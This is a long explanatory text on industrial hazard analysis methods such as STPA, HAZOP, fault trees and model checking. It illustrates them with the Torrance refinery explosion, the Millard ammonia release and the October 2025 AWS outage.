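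A fault tree could start from the event "the steam valve stays open after a tube rupture". It happens if the valve sticks, if the priority module fails, or if the protection system, the backup system and the operator all fail to order closure. Suppose the chances are 1 in 1,000 for the valve, 1 in 10,000 for the priority module, and 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for the three controllers. If the failures are independent, the total is

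0.001 + 0.0001 + (0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.001101,

or about one in 908. Halving the chance that the valve sticks cuts the total by 45%, while a perfect protection system would cut it by only 0.1%. STPA gives no such guidance on where to spend money.

Fault trees can include events that are not failures, so an analyst could also use one to find the conflict over closing the valves. The analyst would have to put "the core overheats" at the top of the tree and include a correct valve closure among the causes. Teikari points out that the method offers no guidance on which events to choose. The STPA table provides some guidance, because each hazardous entry in it can become the top event of a fault tree.

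### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find, and more. Teikari, who reviewed hazard analysis for VTT, a Finnish research centre, summarises four comparisons relevant to this claim.

The most convincing comparison of hazard analysis methods used a real reactor design. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, had analysts examine the design using STPA, HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees, event trees and several other methods. The plant had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA produced a scenario for it. This was a good test because the results could be checked against a real event. But it covered only one accident at one plant, and Teikari's source for the result is a primer on STPA itself.

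Two comparisons came from outside the nuclear industry. Ishimatsu, Leveson and others used STPA to analyse an unmanned Japanese cargo spacecraft. They found all the causes in the space agency's existing fault trees, as well as others such as delayed commands and delayed feedback. Fleming and others re-examined a planned change to American air traffic control and found further causes of communication failures. Both teams included members of Leveson's own research group.

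In the fourth, Song applied STPA to a shutdown system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant that engineers had already studied with FMEA. Song found more hazards, failure modes and causes than they had, but Teikari reports that none of the additional ones was particularly significant.

Teikari gives no counts of scenarios or working hours for any of the four studies. In at least three of them (spacecraft, air traffic and Darlington), STPA was also applied after somebody had already analysed the system another way. A second look would probably have found something new whatever the method. In a fairer test, two fresh teams would get the same documents and the same number of hours, and one would use STPA and the other FMEA.

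Such a test could also show roughly how much both teams had missed. Suppose the first team finds 40 scenarios and the second finds 50, with 30 in common. The second team has found three-quarters of the first team's list. If its 50 scenarios are also three-quarters of all that exist, the total is about 67. The teams have found 60 between them, so about seven remain. For the spacecraft, this kind of estimate is probably too low. STPA covered everything in the fault trees, so the estimate would be that it missed nothing. More likely, the causes in the fault trees were the easy ones, which any careful analyst would find.

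The evidence supports a narrower claim than the *Handbook*'s. STPA often adds scenarios about timing, feedback and interactions, which the older methods tend to miss. Nobody has shown that it reliably finds everything the older methods find. In 2014 Teikari described STPA's results so far as very positive, but listed as a weakness that few applications had been carried out without Leveson or her students.

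### Probabilities, analysts and long lists

STPA produces no probabilities, which matters most when two requirements conflict. The table for the steam valve shows that closing it and not closing it can both be hazardous, but not which is more likely to do harm. Chen, Dinh and colleagues also say in *Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2021) that STPA has no clear method for finding common-cause failures. That is a serious gap for a case like Fukushima, where one flood disabled equipment the designers had meant to be independent.

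Researchers have tried to fill both gaps by combining STPA with fault trees. In HAZCADS, analysts use STPA to find unsafe control actions, then add them to a fault tree alongside equipment failures. In a later version, RESHA, analysts first map the duplicate hardware and then look for anything the duplicates share, such as a controller, an outside supply, a design or a location. Chen and colleagues applied RESHA to a reactor display system with two separate divisions that they assumed to be identical, so one software defect could disable both. At Unit 1, analysts would have needed to find the shared location of the electrical equipment. The combined methods still need a probability for each unsafe action, and there is often too little data to estimate one for software.

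The results also depend heavily on which facts the analyst includes. None of Thomas's four facts concerns electricity, so a blackout appears in the table only as "other cooling inadequate". To find out what the valve does when its controllers lose power, an analyst would have to add whether the controllers have power as a fifth fact.

*STPA-Based Safety Approach on the Emergency Ventilation System in Nuclear Power Plant* (Shukla, Gao and Ayele, 2023) is an example of how an early choice can narrow an analysis. It defines a hazard as a system state or a set of conditions, but the two hazards it lists, a missing automatic signal and a missing manual one, are possible causes of a hazard rather than states of the plant. Because both concern a system that fails to start, the analysts exclude a false alarm that starts the ventilation needlessly, on the grounds that it leads to no loss. That may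 be right for ventilation, but the same choice in an analysis of emergency injection would have excluded what happened at Millstone.

Finally, the lists grow quickly. Adding one yes-or-no fact about electricity to Thomas's table would double it to 32 contexts and 128 judgements. A table with ten yes-or-no facts would have 1,024 contexts and 4,096 judgements for a single command. Thomas calls the full procedure "brute-force" and proposes ways to shorten it. An analyst can write a general rule, such as "closing is hazardous whenever there is no leak or rupture", and have a computer fill in every row it covers. The computer can also merge rows that differ only in a fact that doesn't affect the judgement.

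The scenarios can be condensed too. In the train example, the same mistaken reading that the train is moving appears under three unsafe actions, so the analyst can investigate it once. But the shorter list is still unranked. Engineers with 200 scenarios and money to deal with 20 can rank them by the severity of the loss, but ranking them by risk also requires their frequencies, which STPA leaves out.

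## A refinery unit's automatic standby mode: the Torrance explosion, 2015

On 16 February 2015, the control system at the ExxonMobil refinery in Torrance, California, put a gasoline-making unit into a standby mode called Safe Park because a machine was vibrating. Safe Park was the only safe state, so there was no conflict like the one at Fukushima, where the same valves had to be closed for a broken pipe and open for a blackout. But Safe Park did not stay safe, and part of the unit exploded about 44 hours later.

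The main account of the accident is *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017), by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies.

### Hydrocarbons on one side, air on the other

The unit was a fluid catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into smaller molecules. It uses a powdered catalyst that speeds up the reaction and flows like a liquid when gas blows through it. Hot catalyst meets the oil in a vertical pipe called the riser. The oil turns to vapour and cracks on its way up to the reactor, then flows to the main column, which separates it into products.

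Cracking leaves solid coke on the catalyst. The used catalyst drops through a valve into a second vessel, the regenerator, where air burns off the coke and reheats the catalyst. The catalyst then returns to the riser through another valve. The burnt gas from the regenerator carries some catalyst dust and drives a turbine called the expander, which helps power the air blower. The gas later passes through an electrostatic precipitator, which catches the dust on electrically charged plates. The plates produce sparks in normal operation.

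The reactor and main column therefore hold flammable hydrocarbons, while the regenerator, expander and precipitator hold air or burnt gas. Engineers can't put a wall between the two sides because the catalyst has to circulate through both.

### What Safe Park did

Dust had built up unevenly on the expander's blades and made it vibrate. Workers cleaned the blades by blowing in ground walnut shells, which helped on 12 February but not on the 16th. At 12:50 that afternoon the vibration reached its limit, and the control system started Safe Park.

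| Part of the unit | In Safe Park |
|---|---|
| Both catalyst valves | Close |
| Oil feed to the riser | Stops |
| Air blower and expander | Stop |
| Steam valves on the riser | Open |
| Main column | Still holds hydrocarbons, which keep circulating |
| Precipitator | Stays on |

Two barriers were then supposed to keep hydrocarbons away from the air side. Catalyst would pile up on the closed valve below the reactor and form a plug. Steam would keep the reactor at a higher pressure than the main column, so hydrocarbons could not flow back.

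The plug failed almost at once. Over six years, abrasive catalyst had worn a gap of about 16 square inches in the valve, and the catalyst drained through it into the regenerator. Within nine minutes the catalyst level had fallen below the reactor's lowest sensor, leaving the steam as the only barrier.

### From standby to explosion

Operators then tried four times to restart the expander and failed, probably because catalyst had jammed the blades. Managers wanted someone to look inside the expander while the rest of the unit stayed in Safe Park.

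ExxonMobil's rules normally required workers to bolt a solid metal plate called a blind into the pipes before anyone entered such equipment. Workers could not fit one in the expander's inlet pipe without removing a section of pipe. The refinery had faced the same problem in 2012, when engineers wrote a "Variance", a management-approved exception to the rules. The Variance relied on the closed catalyst valves and a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour. In 2015 a manager took the old Variance to five colleagues one at a time for approval, and none of them checked whether the unit was in the same condition as before.

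On Tuesday afternoon, workers began opening a joint at the expander's outlet, where they planned to fit a blind. By Wednesday morning, steam from the reactor was passing through the worn valve and blowing out of the joint. The work continued, although managers knew the valve was leaking. One wrote in meeting notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?"

A shift supervisor had the steam reduced so that workers could reach the joint safely. By 7:16 a.m. the steam flow into the riser had fallen from about 20,000 pounds an hour to about 7,500, still well above the Variance's minimum. The reactor's pressure was now too low to keep hydrocarbons from flowing back from the main column, through the reactor and the worn valve, and into the air side.

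At 8:07 a supervisor's personal gas alarm detected hydrogen sulphide, which was present in the unit's hydrocarbons. Work continued until about 8:40, when several more alarms went off and operators began to evacuate the area. They raised the steam flow to 35,000 pounds an hour, but the hydrocarbons were already flowing toward the precipitator. The hydrocarbons mixed there with air from boiler fans that were running for a separate troubleshooting job. At 8:48 a spark ignited the mixture.

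### Injuries, damage and a near miss

According to the final report, four contract workers sought first aid for injuries they suffered while running away. The CSB's case page, *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion*, lists two workers with minor injuries. The blast wrecked the precipitator, started two small fires and scattered catalyst dust over the neighbourhood. Debris also fell on an empty building that operators often used. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, and the CSB reported that this cost California drivers an estimated $2.4 billion.

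A large piece of the precipitator landed on scaffolding within a few feet of tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, which can kill at a concentration of 30 parts per million. According to AIHA (2017), an association of workplace-health specialists, one tank held tens of thousands of pounds of the acid in a modified form meant to vaporise less. The CSB could not estimate how bad a leak would have been because ExxonMobil refused to give it the necessary information.

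The precipitator stood about 80 feet from the acid unit, but ExxonMobil had only assessed the danger it posed to units within 50 feet. That is a very short limit for flying metal. When a similar unit exploded at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, in 2018, fragments flew up to 1,200 feet, according to the CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022).

### Why the same plan had worked in 2012

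The Variance was based on the unmodelled assumption that Safe Park would be equally safe each time the unit entered it. Plant data compiled by the CSB show how much the two occasions differed.

| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Steam into the riser (pounds an hour) | About 7,000 | About 7,500 |
| Pressure from catalyst above the closed valve | About 5 psi | About 0 |
| Main column pressure, above atmospheric | About 4 psi | About 9–10 psi |

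In the year of the explosion, the steam flow was slightly higher, but the catalyst plug was gone and the column's pressure had more than doubled. The pressure rose because a heat exchanger was leaking naphtha, a light hydrocarbon, into hot oil that circulated through the column, and the naphtha vaporised there. The refinery should have cleaned and inspected the exchanger in September 2013, but a valve needed to isolate it would not close, so managers postponed the work until June 2015.

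The success in 2012 was therefore poor evidence that the steam flow was adequate. The plug alone may have prevented an accident that year, and the data cannot show whether the reactor's pressure was even above the column's. Nobody had calculated the 2,000-pound minimum. One operator asked a supervisor whether it should be much higher, and the supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

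### A HAZOP of Safe Park

Engineers can question assumptions like these before an accident by carrying out a HAZOP, in which they go through a process section by section looking for deviations. *HIPAP 8* (2011), a guideline from the NSW Department of Planning in Australia, recommends doing this during detailed design, with particular attention to control and safety systems. These include emergency shutdowns, so automatic corrective actions are within the HAZOP's scope.

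A team of engineers and operators first writes down what a section of the plant is meant to do. They then combine a guide word such as "no", "less", "reverse" or "other than" with a quantity such as flow or level to describe a deviation from that intention. For each deviation, the team records possible causes, the consequences if nothing intervenes, and existing safeguards. If the safeguards look too weak, the team recommends a change.

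This example covers the section from the main column through the reactor to the precipitator, with the unit in Safe Park. The intention is that steam keeps hydrocarbons in the column, catalyst covers the closed valve, and the precipitator collects dust from gas that cannot burn. The table shows what a team might have written, and its last column shows whether each safeguard works in this mode.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Listed safeguard | Does it work in Safe Park? |
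|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steam flow | Steam supply fails | Hydrocarbons flow back into the reactor | Catalyst plug | Only if the valve can hold catalyst |
| Less steam flow | Crew reduces it for maintenance | Same | Minimum flow in the Variance | Unknown, as nobody calculated it |
| Reverse flow from column to reactor | Exchanger leak raises column pressure | Same | Steam | Only if reactor pressure stays above column pressure |
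| No catalyst level | Worn valve | Steam or hydrocarbons can reach the air side | Signal that the valve is closed | No, it shows position and not catalyst |
| Precipitator power on in gas other than burnt gas | Hydrocarbons pass the valve | Explosion | Carbon monoxide analysers | No, for reasons given below |

This table was written with hindsight, and a real team might not have thought of the leaking exchanger. The CSB accepted that an ordinary hazard analysis could easily miss it. But the team could have found the remedy without identifying that cause. If they had written "reverse flow" and asked how the crew would notice it, they would have found that the plant had no reliable way to compare the pressures in the reactor and the main column. The CSB proposed an instrument to measure the pressure difference, with a full shutdown if the difference fell too low.

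The precipitator shows a weakness of the method. A team considering "no power" would find that dust could escape, and the designers kept the precipitator running in Safe Park because environmental rules required them to remove the dust. But the danger arose with the power on, as intended, so a team would not find it by applying guide words to the power alone. The team also has to apply "other than" to the gas, or question the intention itself.

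HAZOP also examines one deviation at a time, so a team could accept weak steam by counting on the catalyst plug, then accept a missing plug by counting on the steam. Suppose the plug fails in one standby in 10 and the steam is too weak in one in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen in one standby in 1,000. At Torrance they were not independent, because steam escaped through the open joint when the plug was missing, which led the crew to reduce the steam flow. If a failed plug led to that response half the time, both barriers would fail in one standby in 20.

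### What the refinery's own studies covered

The refinery's hazard studies had covered the danger in general terms. In 2006, three years before the precipitator went into service, the firm that designed it noted in a hazard analysis that flammable vapour could reach the precipitator and explode, and recommended sensors that would switch the precipitator off.

ExxonMobil installed carbon monoxide analysers because its staff reasoned that any hydrocarbons on the air side would partly burn in the hot regenerator and produce carbon monoxide. This was reasonable for normal operation, but in Safe Park the regenerator was too cool to burn the hydrocarbons, so there was no carbon monoxide for the analysers to detect. According to the CSB, the teams that repeated the analysis in 2009 and 2014 did not consider this case either. Replacing the analysers with hydrocarbon detectors may be difficult, since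 these reportedly cannot withstand the heat in those pipes.

Separate reviews of wear and corrosion had the same gap. Staff correctly predicted that the catalyst valve would erode and that the exchanger could leak, but they listed only financial consequences because they assumed normal operation. The company classed the valve as safety-critical and tested it by partly closing it while the unit ran, which showed that it could move but not that it could seal. Company documents assumed four to five years between overhauls, and the company had not assessed the risk of running the valve for more than six.

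It isn't clear how well even a new valve would have sealed. The CSB's *Factual Investigative Update* (2018) reported that the equivalent valve at Superior was designed to shut off flow completely, but in its final report on Superior, the CSB wrote that such valves are not designed to be gas-tight. Some refineries fit a second valve that closes only in standby, so it does not wear out during normal operation.

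### Why normal operation gets most of the attention

The Superior explosion happened during a planned shutdown, when air flowed into the hydrocarbon side, the opposite direction from the flow at Torrance. The refinery's hazard studies had identified this danger but missed how it could arise during a shutdown. The first study, in 1995, relied mainly on piping drawings and assumed steady operation. The team recognised that air could flow from the regenerator to the reactor, and later teams listed the automatic closing of the catalyst valves as a safeguard. But those valves are already closed in a shutdown, so the automatic closing adds no protection. The reactor's low-level alarm is also little help when the reactor is supposed to be empty.

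Even the correct pressures change during a shutdown. The regenerator normally runs at a higher pressure than the reactor, but its pressure should then be lower, so that any leak through the valves carries steam into the air side. Superior's written procedure wrongly specified the reverse. The 2016 team reported that it had "implicitly studied" start-up and shutdown, but the CSB found that most of the team's scenarios seemed to come from normal operation.

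Operators also have less experience with these modes. Catalytic crackers often run for about five years between planned shutdowns, so many operators have never carried one out in their present job. Much of the work is manual, and a piping drawing doesn't show the order of the steps or what happens if somebody skips one.

Start-up and shutdown get less attention than their risk warrants. About 65% of process safety incidents occur during these modes, according to *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (Ebrahim and Luna, 2013). If a plant spent 5% of its time in them, an incident would be about 35 times as likely in an hour of start-up or shutdown as in an hour of normal operation.

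Tew and Bridges (2026), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, estimate that most hazard analyses address less than 10% of the hazards of start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. Many teams try to fill the gap by adding one line, such as "deviation during start-up", to each section of an ordinary HAZOP. *Lessons Learned from Scenarios Found during PHA*, from the same consultancy, estimates that this shortcut finds only 5–10% of the scenarios unique to those modes. The firm trains analysts, so it has an interest in the answer, and any count of missed scenarios depends on an estimate of how many exist. Still, Torrance and Superior both fit the pattern of hazard analyses missing dangers in these modes.

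A better approach is to run the HAZOP on the written procedure. Ebrahim and Luna describe going through it step by step and asking what happens if workers skip a step, delay it or do it out of order. Applied to the Variance, this would have exposed a missing step. In 2012 the engineers agreed that the job needed both catalyst and steam, and used a pressure reading to confirm that the catalyst was there, but they never wrote that check into the Variance. The same instrument was available in 2015 and would have shown that the catalyst plug was missing, but managers did not monitor it.

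This approach requires a procedure to examine. ExxonMobil had procedures for entering Safe Park and for returning to normal operation, but none for running the unit while it was in Safe Park.

### How long does a safe state stay safe?

A plant's condition keeps changing during standby. At Torrance, the valve had been wearing for six years before Safe Park began, the leak put extra pressure on the column, and workers opened the air side on the second day. A HAZOP team can account for time by asking what happens if standby lasts longer than intended, begins with worn equipment, or coincides with maintenance.

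Managers stayed in Safe Park because it allowed a faster restart and because they believed that a full shutdown would be more dangerous. The second reason is plausible, given what happened at Superior. If a full shutdown and cold restart adds a chance q of an explosion, and each hour of standby carries a chance r, then staying in standby for another T hours is safer only if rT is less than q.

Suppose that q is one in 10,000. With both barriers working, r might be one in a million per hour, and standby would be the safer choice for up to 100 hours. With only the steam working, r might be one in 20,000 per hour, and the limit would fall to two hours. These figures are invented, and a refinery could only estimate the real ones roughly. Even so, the calculation shows why the crew needs a rule for what to do when a barrier fails, as well as a time limit for when both are working.

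The CSB wanted such limits for every mode of operation, including standby. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends keeping the reactor at a higher pressure than both adjacent vessels until workers have inserted a blind at the column's inlet. For long maintenance, a blind is a much better barrier than steam because nobody has to maintain a flow.

The Torrance refinery, which ExxonMobil sold in 2016, later told the CSB that it had set limits for the steam barrier and written a Safe Park procedure. Its instructions now cover the loss of the catalyst plug, the loss of steam pressure and a precipitator that fails to switch off. However, some industry references indicate that a precipitator can still ignite gas hours after it loses power, so switching it off may not prevent an explosion.

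## Restarting after a power failure: the Millard ammonia release, 2010

The danger at the Millard Refrigerated Services warehouse in Theodore, Alabama, arose when equipment resumed operation, whereas at Torrance it grew while the unit was in standby. On the morning of 23 August 2010, after a long power failure, a controller returned a group of freezer coils to cooling while they were still full of hot, high-pressure gas. The resulting surge burst a coil indoors and a 12-inch pipe on the roof, releasing 32,100 pounds of ammonia.

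The cloud drifted a quarter of a mile across a canal to a site where more than 800 people were working on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill clean-up. According to the CSB's *Key Lessons for Preventing Hydraulic Shock in Industrial Refrigeration Systems* (2015), 153 people reported exposure. Hospitals admitted 32 of them, four to intensive care. One Millard worker briefly lost consciousness while climbing down from a crane and fell onto a ship's deck.

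### How hot-gas defrosting works

Liquid ammonia, as cold as −40°F, boils inside a freezer's coils and absorbs heat from the air. The vapour leaves through a "suction" pipe towards the compressors. Frost builds up on the outside of the coils and slows the cooling, so the controller regularly melts it by sending hot ammonia gas through them. The valves have to move in a fixed order:

1. **Pump-out:** The liquid feed valve closes while the fans keep running, so the liquid left in the coil boils away.
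2. **Soft gas:** The suction valve closes, which cuts the coil off from the cold pipework. A small valve then lets hot gas in gradually.
3. **Main hot gas:** A larger valve opens, and gas at about 110°F and 100 psi melts the frost.
4. **Bleed:** The hot-gas valves close, and another valve slowly lets the pressure out.
5. **Cooling:** The suction and liquid feed valves open, and the fans restart.

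### What the reset did

The power had failed the previous afternoon and stayed off for more than seven hours. After it returned, hot gas entered the coils for a defrost, and a few minutes later an operator who was troubleshooting cleared an alarm. This reset the control sequence and interrupted the defrost, which led to the accident. The controller then had no record that the coils held gas, so it opened the suction and liquid feed valves together.

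A programming error allowed the controller to go from soft gas straight to cooling without the bleed. Nobody had noticed, because an uninterrupted defrost always included the bleed. The valves moved exactly as commanded, but the commands caused the accident because the controller's process model was wrong.

Liquid ammonia had collected in the coils during the outage and a quiet night, which probably also contributed to the release. The pump-out lasted 15 minutes instead of the intended 20, so some liquid was probably still there when the hot gas arrived.

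### Hydraulic shock

Hot ammonia gas condenses when it meets much colder liquid. At −40°F, the vapour takes up about 1,000 times as much space as the same mass of liquid, so the condensing gas leaves a near-vacuum and the surrounding liquid rushes in. When that liquid hits an end cap or a closed valve, it stops abruptly and the pressure jumps. High-pressure gas can also drive slugs of liquid along a pipe until they hit something. The CSB thought both had probably happened at Millard.

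The pressure rises by roughly ρcv, where ρ is the liquid's density, c is the speed of a pressure wave through it, and v is the liquid's speed before it stops. For cold ammonia in a steel pipe, ρ is about 690 kilograms per cubic metre and c is roughly 1,500 metres per second. At an assumed liquid speed of 10 metres per second, the pressure would rise by about 1,500 psi, or seven times the system's highest normal operating pressure.

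Millard's designers had saved money by connecting four coils to one set of valves. The reset therefore released 60 cubic feet of gas into the suction pipe, instead of the 15 that a single coil would have released. The smaller amount might only have made the pipes bang or shake.

### The CSB's lessons

The CSB published five lessons. Designers should give each large coil its own valves, and program controllers to bleed any coil that was defrosting before an interruption. Operators should allow enough time for pump-out and avoid interrupting a defrost by hand, and passwords should restrict overrides to trained staff. If workers can't quickly isolate a leak, they should press the emergency stop. At Millard, three employees went onto the roof to close valves while the rest of the system kept feeding the leak. They took about four hours to isolate the leak.

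The automatic bleed is the most valuable of these measures because it makes a reset safe no matter who triggers it, whereas a password only limits who can make the mistake. The emergency stop also depends on the bleed, because using the stop can interrupt defrosts in other freezers that somebody will later have to restart.

### Comparing the stored step with the coil

An analyst could have found the flaw with a small table. Each row would be a step the controller might start after an interruption, and each column would be a condition the coil might actually be in.

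| Step the controller starts | Cold liquid, low pressure | Nearly empty, low pressure | Hot gas, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Safe | Safe | Unsafe: gas rushes into the cold suction pipe |
| Pump-out | Safe | Safe | Unsafe: the suction valve is open here too |
| Soft gas | Unsafe: gas can drive liquid through the coil | Safe | Safe |
| Main hot gas | Unsafe: same, with more force | Unsafe: skips the gradual start | Safe |
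| Bleed | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The analyst then interrupts the cycle at each step, applies the reset and lets the controller resume. Millard's reset led to cooling, so only the first row applies. Resuming is harmless after an interruption during cooling or pump-out because the coil is at low pressure. It is unsafe after an interruption during soft gas or main hot gas, when the coil is full of high-pressure gas, or during the bleed before the pressure has fallen.

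Storing the current step in battery-backed memory would fix this for short interruptions, but after a long outage the stored step might no longer match the state of the coil. Suppose the power fails 14 minutes into a 15-minute pump-out, and liquid collects in the coil before the power returns. A controller that continues from the stored time will run the pump-out for one more minute and then send hot gas into the liquid.

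Starting with a full bleed is the only choice with no unsafe outcome, and it delays cooling by only a few minutes. But this assumes the bleed works. If the bleed valve has jammed shut, a controller that relies on a timer will still open the suction valve on a pressurised coil, so it is better to check a pressure sensor first.

### Letting a computer try every sequence

A model checker is a program that does this exhaustively for systems too large to write out by hand. The analyst describes the possible starting states, how each state can lead to others, and a property that must always hold, such as "the suction valve is never open while the coil pressure is high". The program begins with the starting states and repeatedly adds every state reachable in one step until it finds no new ones. If no state in the final set breaks the property, the property holds for the model. Otherwise, the program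 outputs a sequence of events that leads to a violation.

The model has to include interruptions. Bohlender and Kowalewski (2018) do this in *Design & Verification of Restart-robust Industrial Control Software* by allowing a restart in every cycle of the program. In their example, a program's first cycle clears a "first run" flag and sets a variable b to 2, and every later cycle divides 1,234 by b. After a restart, the flag stays cleared but b returns to 0, so the program divides by zero, which can't happen in uninterrupted operation.

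Storing b as well solves the problem if the controller saves both values at the end of each cycle. If it saves each value as soon as it changes, a restart can happen between the two saves, leaving the flag cleared and b still at 0. So even storing every variable does not guarantee a safe restart.

Stored values can also become wrong while the controller is off. Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes software that locks a railway point at whichever end it has reached. The model checker found a scenario in which staff move the point by hand from end B to end A while the controller is offline. The controller restarts with "at B" still in memory, and the point stays locked when it should be free to move.

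*Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation* (Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman, 2021) reports that the Finnish research centre VTT found 57 design faults in nuclear control logic between 2008 and 2019, 21 of which could cause spurious actuation. Most of the designs had already been through conventional checks, which suggests that model checking finds faults that other methods miss. However, VTT often examined systems in isolation, so some of the faults may not matter in a real plant.

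One fault appeared only after a reboot. The sensor readings were invalid at first, so the logic used a default value of zero. If the readings became valid in the same cycle in which an operator switched on the control mode, the logic stored zero as its target and sent a needless "close" command. To trigger the fault, a tester would have had to reboot the system and then make both events happen in the same cycle.

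The model of that system had 4.6 × 10¹⁸ reachable states. Examining them one at a time, at a million per second, would take about 146,000 years. Model checkers avoid this by using formulas that each describe a huge number of states. VTT's checker analysed another model, with about 10⁵⁹ states, in less than two seconds.

### When the model of the plant is wrong

The proof applies only to the model. If an analyst's model of Millard's controller had assumed that the pressure in a coil disappears as soon as the hot-gas valves close, the checker would have "proved" the reset safe, because in that model the suction valve could never open onto high pressure.

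Pakonen and colleagues warn that a plant model can accidentally exclude behaviour that matters for safety. They usually leave the plant out and let the controller's inputs vary freely, which allows some scenarios that could not really happen. But *Combining closed-loop test generation and execution by means of model checking* (2019) points out that many safety properties refer to conditions in the plant, so an analyst cannot express them using only the controller's inputs and outputs.

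Both approaches would have been useful at Millard. An analyst could have checked the rule "once hot gas has entered, keep the suction valve closed until the bleed has finished" without a model of the coil. This check would have exposed the programming error, but it would not have shown that liquid could collect during an outage and make a normal pump-out too short.

A program and the property it is checked against can also share a mistake. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written control programs on a simulated plant. One program passed its formal checks but could not hand a workpiece to a receiver. The same AI workflow had generated the program and its properties, and both required confirmation of receipt before release, but in the plant the release had to come first. A separately built simulation exposed the error, which is a good reason to have different people write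 the program and the plant model. The simulation could also have errors, since the researchers had not compared it with measurements from real equipment.

### Reassuring evidence from nuclear plants

Restoring power often does no serious harm. The NRC's *Issue 160* examined the risk after emergency equipment started needlessly in three events at boiling water reactors. Its staff searched more than 35,000 event reports filed after 1980 and found 198 in which pumps or valves operated needlessly around a loss and return of power. In 8 of them, the return of power set off the equipment. None was a significant accident precursor.

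The staff estimated that changes at 111 reactors would cost $46.4 million and spare the public 4,230 man-rem of radiation (one man-rem is a dose of one rem to one person), or about $11,000 per man-rem. The NRC's usual benchmark at the time was $1,000. Workers would also have received about 7,100 man-rem while installing and inspecting the new equipment, more than the public would have avoided. The NRC dropped the issue, which was reasonable given these figures.

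The search is weaker evidence that such events are harmless. It missed the three events that had prompted it, probably because excess voltage had caused them rather than a loss of power. Eight events are also too few to rule out serious harm, since even if 31% of such events were serious, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none among eight. The search is therefore reassuring mainly because the reports so rarely described such events.

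In a later nuclear case, the NRC told Constellation Energy Nuclear Group that poor procedures for recovering from a loss of control power had led to the loss of all shutdown cooling at a reactor. The water would have boiled in less than two hours, but operators restored cooling in time.

The NRC's conclusion applies poorly to a refrigeration plant. A reactor has duplicate safety systems and a containment building, so a needless start usually causes serious harm only if other things fail too. At Millard, one wrong set of valve movements was enough to cause serious harm. The remedy is also much cheaper there, because adding a bleed to a control program requires no work in radiation. And American reactor owners have to report many kinds of malfunction, so a lack of serious reports is better evidence that serious events are rare than it would be in an industry without that duty.

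With more freezers, an interruption is also more likely to come at a bad moment. If each of Millard's eight freezers had hot gas in its coils for one hour a day, at independent times, a plant-wide reset at a random moment would interrupt at least one of them during that hour about 29% of the time. Many of these resets might cause only a mild shock, but in 2007 hydraulic shock caused a similar release at another cold-storage company, and the ammonia exploded.

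## Recovery software that prolonged an outage: Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Like the controller at Millard, a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, acted on wrong information. On 19 October 2025, it relied on an outdated check and left a database service in Northern Virginia without an internet address. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the region took more than 14 hours to recover, partly because its recovery systems became overloaded or took working equipment out of service.

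NPR's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) lists Venmo, Reddit, United Airlines and the companies behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity among those that reported disruptions. The times below are in Pacific time and come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | The database's address disappears |
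| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the address, and server management becomes stuck |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the server managers |
| 5:28 AM | Server management recovers, and a backlog of network updates follows |
| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects that health checks are failing |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover |
| 10:36 AM | Network updates are back to normal speed |
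| 1:50 PM | New servers start normally |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

### How the database lost its address

Computers find an internet service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. The database, DynamoDB, has hundreds of load balancers in each region to share out requests, and its DNS records change constantly as AWS adds or repairs equipment. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. They run in separate groups of data centres so that one can carry on if the others fail.

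That night, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was now out of date, but it did not repeat it.
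4. The second Enactor began its usual clean-up and deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied. These included the old plan that was now in use.

The name then pointed to no address. Deleting the active plan also blocked every later update by the Enactors, so engineers had to repair the damage by hand.

The Enactors used a lock to take turns. In a talk transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS engineer Craig Howard explained that they stored the lock in DNS because a lock stored in DynamoDB would be unavailable when DynamoDB needed repair. The lock kept two Enactors from changing an address at the same moment, but it did not stop an Enactor from applying an old plan after a new one. To prevent that, the Enactor would have to compare the plans again as part of the change. A check that stopped the clean-up from deleting the active plan would also have prevented the outage.

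Howard described a smaller mistake that any designer of automation could easily make. The team had given the records long machine-generated identifiers because normally only machines would read them. Tired engineers had to read them in the middle of the night, which slowed the repair.

### Why new servers would not start

AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its own physical machines. Management programs keep a "lease" on each machine and renew it every few minutes using the DynamoDB database. While DynamoDB was unreachable, these leases gradually expired. Servers already running kept working, but AWS could not start new ones on machines whose leases had expired.

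When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the managers tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that renewals timed out before they finished, and the managers put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says its engineers had no established procedure for it. After trying several remedies, they limited incoming work and restarted selected managers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were restored 74 minutes later.

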